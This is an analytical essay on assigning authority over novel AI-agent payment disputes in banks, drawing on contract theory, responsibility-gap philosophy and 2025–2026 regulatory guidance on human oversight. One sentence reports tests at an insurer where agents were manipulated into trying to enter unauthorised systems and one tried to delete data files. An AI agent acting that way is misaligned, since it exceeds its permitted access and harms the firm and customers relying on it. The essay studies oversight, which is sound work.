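In *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (1990), Hart and John Moore asked who should own an asset. In one of their examples, a chef can spend 100 preparing to cook meals that a tycoon on a yacht would value at 240. If the yacht's skipper owns it, the chef has to bargain with both the skipper and the tycoon, expects a third of the 240, or 80, and so doesn't prepare. If the tycoon owns the yacht, the skipper can be replaced, so the chef bargains only with the tycoon, expects 120, and prepares. Ownership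 should therefore be assigned to best encourage worthwhile effort that a contract can't specify.

Suppose only a bank's software supplier can add a third outcome for disputed transactions, besides "authorised" and "unauthorised". The bank's disputes staff could spend months learning how customers' AI agents go wrong, but the bank would have to pay whatever the supplier asked before anyone could use that knowledge. The bank has more reason to train its staff if the contract lets it override the software and add outcomes itself.

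Hart and Moore assume that once the unforeseen event happens, the parties will bargain to an efficient outcome, so residual authority affects only how they share the gains and how much effort they make beforehand. That assumption is doubtful for the customer who is buying a house on Friday, because a bank that can delay its decision may wait until she accepts a poor offer.

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield applied this theory to AI in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019). They liken the goal that developers give a machine to a contract, since neither can mention everything that matters. An employee told to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase, because everyone understands that the job includes not breaking things, but a robot rewarded only for moving boxes may knock it over. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that AI systems need some way to draw on the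 custom, shared norms and courts that fill the gaps in an employee's contract.

Language models have become better at recognizing what people expect of each other because they have read a great deal about it. But while people agree about many familiar situations, they don't yet agree about what should happen when an AI agent mistakenly sends someone's house deposit to an honest stranger. When shared norms don't settle a matter, people usually turn to someone with the authority to decide it, such as a judge, and a bank's software also needs someone to whom it can refer such cases.

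### Authority on paper and in practice

A person can have the right to make a decision without controlling it. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A boss who knows little about a proposal will usually approve it if the better-informed subordinate recommending it has similar enough interests, because following that recommendation is better than choosing blindly.

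In a simple version of the model, a reviewer learns enough to judge a case with probability *E*, and the software has a recommendation with probability *e*. The software then has real authority with probability

$$(1 - E)\,e$$

If the reviewer properly investigates one file in ten and the software always recommends something, the software in effect decides 90% of the cases. Doubling the reviewer's caseload might cut that to one file in twenty, raising the software's share to 95% without anyone at the bank changing a policy or signing anything.

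Aghion and Tirole also found that giving authority away encourages subordinates to research ideas, which they have little reason to do if they expect the boss to overrule every one. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Susan Athey, Kevin Bryan and Joshua Gans, 2020) applies this to AI. In its model, an organisation gives a decision either to an AI whose choices match the organisation's aims more closely or to an employee who has to make an effort to learn which option is best. If the AI will decide, the employee stops trying. When the employee's effort is valuable, the organisation may do better to let the employee decide, and even to invest less in making the AI reliable.

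This arrangement would suit 100,000 routine disputes poorly, because the employee's effort adds little. It makes more sense for the £50,000 payment, because somebody has to phone the firm to find out about the wages. However, the model assumes that effort reveals which option is best. In a novel conflict, effort reveals who will suffer under each option, and the employee still has to choose.

### Who deserves the blame?

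The philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap" in 2004. We normally blame people only for what they could control and foresee. The makers and users of a machine that learns can't always predict what it will do, so Matthias concluded that in some cases nobody can fairly be blamed for the result, and that society must either give up such machines or accept that gap.

A rule engine with only two codes doesn't create a responsibility gap, because somebody chose those codes and could have added a third. An AI agent that invents its own way of handling a dispute comes closer to creating one, but the bank still chose to let an unpredictable system handle customers' money and can answer for that choice. Daniel Tigard argued in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) that people hold one another responsible in several ways, some of which remain available when nobody could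 have predicted the outcome. The customer can still ask the bank for an explanation and for her money, whether or not anyone there behaved badly.

In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), John Danaher suggests that some responsibility gaps may be welcome. He considers tragic choices, in which important moral claims conflict and no option satisfies them all. Handing such a choice to a machine might spare people some of the burden of making it. This is the best argument for letting software decide a novel conflict. But most of the relief would go to the bank's employee, while the customer and the firm would lose the person who could explain the decision or change it. The bank would also have a financial interest in classifying its decisions as tragic choices.

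Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes systems in which the nearest human operator takes misplaced blame for a failure, which protects the technology's reputation. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a control panel light showed that the system had sent a signal to close a valve, but the valve was stuck open. Operators misread the situation and received much of the blame.

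Elish based her argument on a few famous accidents, so it doesn't show how often this happens. A bank normally pays the customer, but a disputes officer can still lose a bonus or a job for approving a bad output. The customer could end up in the same position if the bank accuses her of carelessness for trusting an agent the bank had encouraged her to connect.

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, 2018), which grew out of the debate about autonomous weapons, sets two conditions for avoiding both problems. Under "tracking", the system must respond to the moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. Under "tracing", it must be possible to trace an outcome to at least one person who understands what the system can do and accepts responsibility for its effects.

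A two-code rule engine fails the tracking condition in the £50,000 case because it can't respond to the wages or the Friday deadline, no matter how many employees approve its output. Software that handled both well could meet the condition without anyone approving each case, so meaningful human control doesn't require a person to watch every decision.

Tracking is harder to apply when the reasons conflict. Software that kept the bank's payouts as low as possible might track the bank's reasons perfectly but not its customers'. The tracing condition has a weakness too, because a bank could name a responsible person but give them no budget and no power to stop the software. That person would be a crumple zone, taking the blame for failures they had little power to prevent.

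### What regulators recommend

Regulators have mostly described kinds of oversight and left firms to match them to cases. The June 2026 draft from the Financial Stability Board lists six common forms, which would do quite different things for the customer:

| Form of oversight | What people do | In the £50,000 case |
|---|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop | Approve every decision | Someone approves one of two codes, neither of which fits |
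| AI-in-the-loop | Respond to alerts from AI that monitors performance | Someone looks only if the monitor finds the case odd |
| Human-on-the-loop | Step in periodically, or when confidence is low, for example | Someone steps in if the software is unsure of the code |
| Human-in-command | Set the limits of the system's autonomy | A manager could have barred the software from closing such cases |
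| Kill switch | Stop the system or reduce its autonomy | The bank prevents further errors, but she is still short of money |
| Contestability | Hear appeals and provide redress | She can appeal, perhaps after Friday |

The draft defines meaningful oversight as people having enough "ability, authority, and incentive to intervene", which is close to what Aghion and Tirole would recommend. It suggests that firms reward reviewers for the quality of their decisions, record who is responsible at each stage of a system's life, and have staff who didn't build the system monitor it. For agents that move money, it suggests that one or two people approve transactions above a certain value, and that the agents have no direct access to payment systems. It doesn't cover who should bear a loss that no rule assigns.

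The Financial Stability Board (FSB) published the final version of its sound practices for AI adoption on 15 October 2026. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) describes the 12 practices as voluntary, although Skadden's *The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) had predicted from the draft that they would probably influence supervisors. According to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, firms should now set clear, risk-based triggers for when an AI agent must seek a person's approval, and more intensive oversight is critical in higher-risk uses.

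The final text also drops a suggestion that firms adapt their staff procedures to treat agents as "synthetic employees". It warns instead that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret goals in unexpected ways. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes a further warning that an agent's capabilities can change when it receives new tools or prompts. This is a good reason to drop the comparison, because a manager might give an employee a higher spending limit after a year of good decisions, but an agent's good record may mean little once somebody has changed its instructions. DIGIT reports that in tests at a large life insurer, people could manipulate agents into trying to enter unauthorised systems, and one agent tried to delete data files.

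The Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA), a trade body for large financial firms, had also objected to "synthetic employees" in its response to the draft. GFMA (2026) supported most of the practices but opposed anything that might require human oversight in every case. It argued that automated controls, alerts and independent testing may work better than manual checks in low-risk uses, and that rules tied to today's technology would soon be outdated. It wanted supervisors to judge oversight by whether it works rather than whether a review step formally exists.

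Although these firms would save money if supervisors agreed, the evidence on reviewers partly supports them. However, a supervisor can judge whether oversight works only if good decisions can be recognised. That is possible for fraud, where the bank eventually learns which payments were fraudulent. For a novel conflict, supervisors would be able to check little except whether a capable person had the power to decide and used it.

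GFMA also asked for recognition that responsibility is shared along the supply chain, because banks often can't see how a supplier trained its model and may lack the bargaining power to find out. This is a fair reason to make suppliers disclose more, but a weaker one for reducing what the bank owes its customers, who know even less about the model and had no part in choosing it.

Asian regulators have chosen somewhat different triggers. In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines under which firms would rate each use of AI by its impact, its complexity and how heavily the firm relies on it. In January 2026, Singapore's government published a cross-industry *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. It recommends limiting in advance what an agent can access and requiring a person's approval at important checkpoints, such as before an irreversible action.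 In an August 2024 circular on generative AI, the Hong Kong Monetary Authority told banks to keep a person in control of customer-facing uses during the early stage of deployment.

Time in operation is a poor basis for reducing human review of novel conflicts. A system that has run smoothly for two years can still receive a new kind of dispute, and by then the bank may have moved its reviewers elsewhere.

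The UK's FCA expects firms to set escalation triggers, in addition to following its existing rules on named senior managers, according to The Paypers. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer note that the FCA's examples of good and poor practice also apply to tools that only support staff decisions, so a tool is still covered when an employee gives final approval. The FCA also plans to extend incident reporting to significant AI failures and near misses, according to Legal 500. These reports could help banks handle novel conflicts if they included cases where the software worked as designed but had no suitable answer.

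The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* reports that some authorities, members of Iosco, are experimenting with using AI to supervise AI, a practice it calls "AI as a judge". This could help with volume, since software can read every file. But if the monitor was trained on the same past disputes as the system it checks, both may treat the £50,000 payment as an ordinary transfer.

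### An allocation table

The table below combines these theories with the regulators' triggers. It is not an established standard, and nobody has tested it in a bank. It sorts disputes by whether a precedent exists, whether legitimate claims compete, how much harm a wrong decision could do, and whether the bank could undo that harm. "Pays" refers to who bears the loss before any appeal or legal claim.

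| Type of case | Investigates | Decides | Signs | Can overrule | Pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Precedent exists; harm small and reversible** (the £80 coat) | Software | Software | Head of disputes, for the rule | Disputes officer, on request | Whoever the rule names |
| **Precedent exists; harm large or hard to undo** (a suspicious £50,000 payment to a builder) | Software, then an officer | Officer | Officer, plus a second person above a set sum | Team manager | Whoever the rule names |
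| **No precedent; no competing claims** (a customer in hospital who can't complete a face scan) | Officer | Officer | Officer | Team manager | Bank, for any extra cost |
| **No precedent; competing claims; harm small and reversible** (an AI agent overpays by £90) | Officer, who hears both sides | Officer, within a budget | Officer, with brief reasons | Named executive | Bank, provisionally |
| **No precedent; competing claims; harm large or hard to undo** (the £50,000 payment) | Case lead, who hears both sides | Named executive outside the disputes team | The same executive, with full reasons | Panel with an outside member | Bank, provisionally |

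Precedent is the first thing to consider when dividing authority between people and software, because it determines whether there is a right answer for software to find. The risk of large or irreversible harm justifies a check by a person, but doesn't by itself make a case unsuitable for software.

Elish's argument is the main reason for the signature column. In the first row, the head of disputes signs for the rule and answers for its effects on thousands of people, so no officer signs thousands of outputs that nobody had time to read. In the lower rows, the person who made the decision signs for it and has the money to carry it out.

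The bank should pay provisionally because it loses little by being out of pocket for a month, while a customer or a small firm may lose something that no later payment can restore. The bank need not bear the loss in the end, since it may have a claim against the supplier of the customer's agent, or a good argument that the customer should bear part of the loss.

Cases can also move between rows. One £90 overpayment belongs in the fourth row, but if 20,000 customers make the same complaint, the executive should make one decision that covers them all.

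### The £50,000 payment in practice

Suppose the customer reports the payment on Tuesday morning. The software collects the login records, the instruction the bank received and, if she agrees, her agent's log. It then stops without choosing a code, because the bank has set it to stop whenever a customer says her own AI agent exceeded its instructions. A case lead takes over that afternoon.

The case lead's first job is to keep as many options open as possible until the executive can decide. If the bank's terms allow it to freeze the firm's money, it can limit the freeze to the £20,000 and end it on Thursday. The case lead phones the firm and asks what it has to pay this week. If a bill can't wait, the bank can release enough to cover it. The call may also produce something better than a freeze, such as the firm's written promise to keep the money available.

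The customer needs to know by Thursday whether she can buy the house. One cheap option is to ask the seller to complete the sale a few days late, with the bank covering the seller's costs. If the seller refuses, the bank could give her a provisional credit of £50,000, which she would have to repay if the final decision goes against her.

At 6% interest, £50,000 for 30 days costs the bank about £250. The greater danger is that she puts the money into the house and can't repay it. If the £20,000 is safe, the bank has £30,000 at risk, and a one-in-ten chance of losing all of it would cost £3,000 on average. That is a lot to pay for more time, but it may be reasonable if she would otherwise lose her home. Her mortgage lender could still object, as it could to the loan considered earlier.

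The executive then has perhaps two weeks to hear from both sides in writing. Suppose the firm agrees to return the £20,000. The executive might decide that the bank will cover the remaining £30,000 and try to recover it from the agent's supplier, or that the customer should bear some of it because she ignored a warning about spending limits. The table doesn't determine which is right. The decision binds only the bank, and the customer and the firm keep any legal claims they have against each other. Either can ask the panel to review the decision, and the customer can go on to the ombudsman.

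The executive's decision sets a precedent, so the bank should record the facts that mattered, the options it rejected and why. A two-page note for staff costs far less than a new code, so the bank could rely on the note until it knows whether such disputes are common.

If they are, the head of disputes can sign a rule for the software. The rule should be narrow at first, perhaps covering only payments at least five times larger than the customer instructed, to a recipient who acted honestly. It should also expire after, say, six months unless somebody renews it. The executive made the first decision in a hurry with one customer's house at stake, which is a poor basis for treating thousands of later customers the same way forever. Sharing an anonymised summary with other banks and the ombudsman would save them from having to work out the same problem from scratch.

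The bank could also prevent many of these disputes by asking customers to confirm any unusually large payment from an agent, and this change may be the most useful result of the case.

### Where the arrangement could fail

An executive and a panel are too slow to decide together in a market emergency. NSCC waived Robinhood's charge just 19 minutes before trading began. In such a case, the named executive has to decide alone and the panel should review the decision afterwards. A deputy must be reachable at night. If nobody decides in time, the software will apply some default, so the executive should choose that default in advance.

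At £20 each, checking the 3,000 unfamiliar disputes estimated earlier would cost £60,000 a year. If each of the 300 novel conflicts among them then takes ten hours of a case lead's time at £40 an hour and two hours of an executive's at £150 an hour, that adds £210,000. The total of £270,000 is less than 14 pence for each of the bank's 2 million disputes.

This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that the software flags exactly the right 3,000 cases. If it flags 20 cases for every unfamiliar one, the checks alone cost £1.2 million. The cost therefore depends much more on how well the bank detects unfamiliar cases than on how long an executive gets to decide them.

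The bank has a conflict of interest because it decides the case and may have to pay for it. Taking the decision away from the disputes team helps, because that team's manager may have a target for refunds. But the executive still works for the bank, and the bank presumably pays the panel's outside member. The firm is in the weakest position, since the bank has more to gain from pleasing its own customer. An appeal open to both sides gives the firm some protection.

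Generosity can also cause trouble, because customers who know that the bank will cover an agent's mistakes have less reason to set spending limits, and suppliers have less reason to improve their agents. Congress made a similar complaint about NSCC's waivers. The bank could require a customer to set a limit after her first such claim. It could also report every exception to its board, including the amount and who benefited, so that the board could see whether large customers were getting exceptions that small ones weren't.

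An executive with 300 cases a year may start approving whatever the file suggests without really reviewing it. The bank can remove what Aghion and Tirole call the software's "real authority" by having it recommend nothing, but the executive then loses suggestions that might have been good, such as a payment plan nobody had considered. EthicAI's approach is a reasonable compromise, in which the executive forms a first view before seeing the software's suggestions. The software would still have some influence because it chose which records went into the file, so the case lead should ask both parties whether anything is missing.

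This division of authority depends on somebody noticing that no precedent applies, and in most banks software sorts the disputes. If it codes the £50,000 payment "authorised", the executive never hears of it. The intake software then has the real authority over novel conflicts, regardless of how the table divides it. The bank can weaken that control by having staff read a random sample of closed disputes, and by letting either party reach a person simply by saying that none of the available codes describes what happened. Some people will misuse this route to get a second hearing for a bad claim, but an officer can reject most of these claims in half an hour each.
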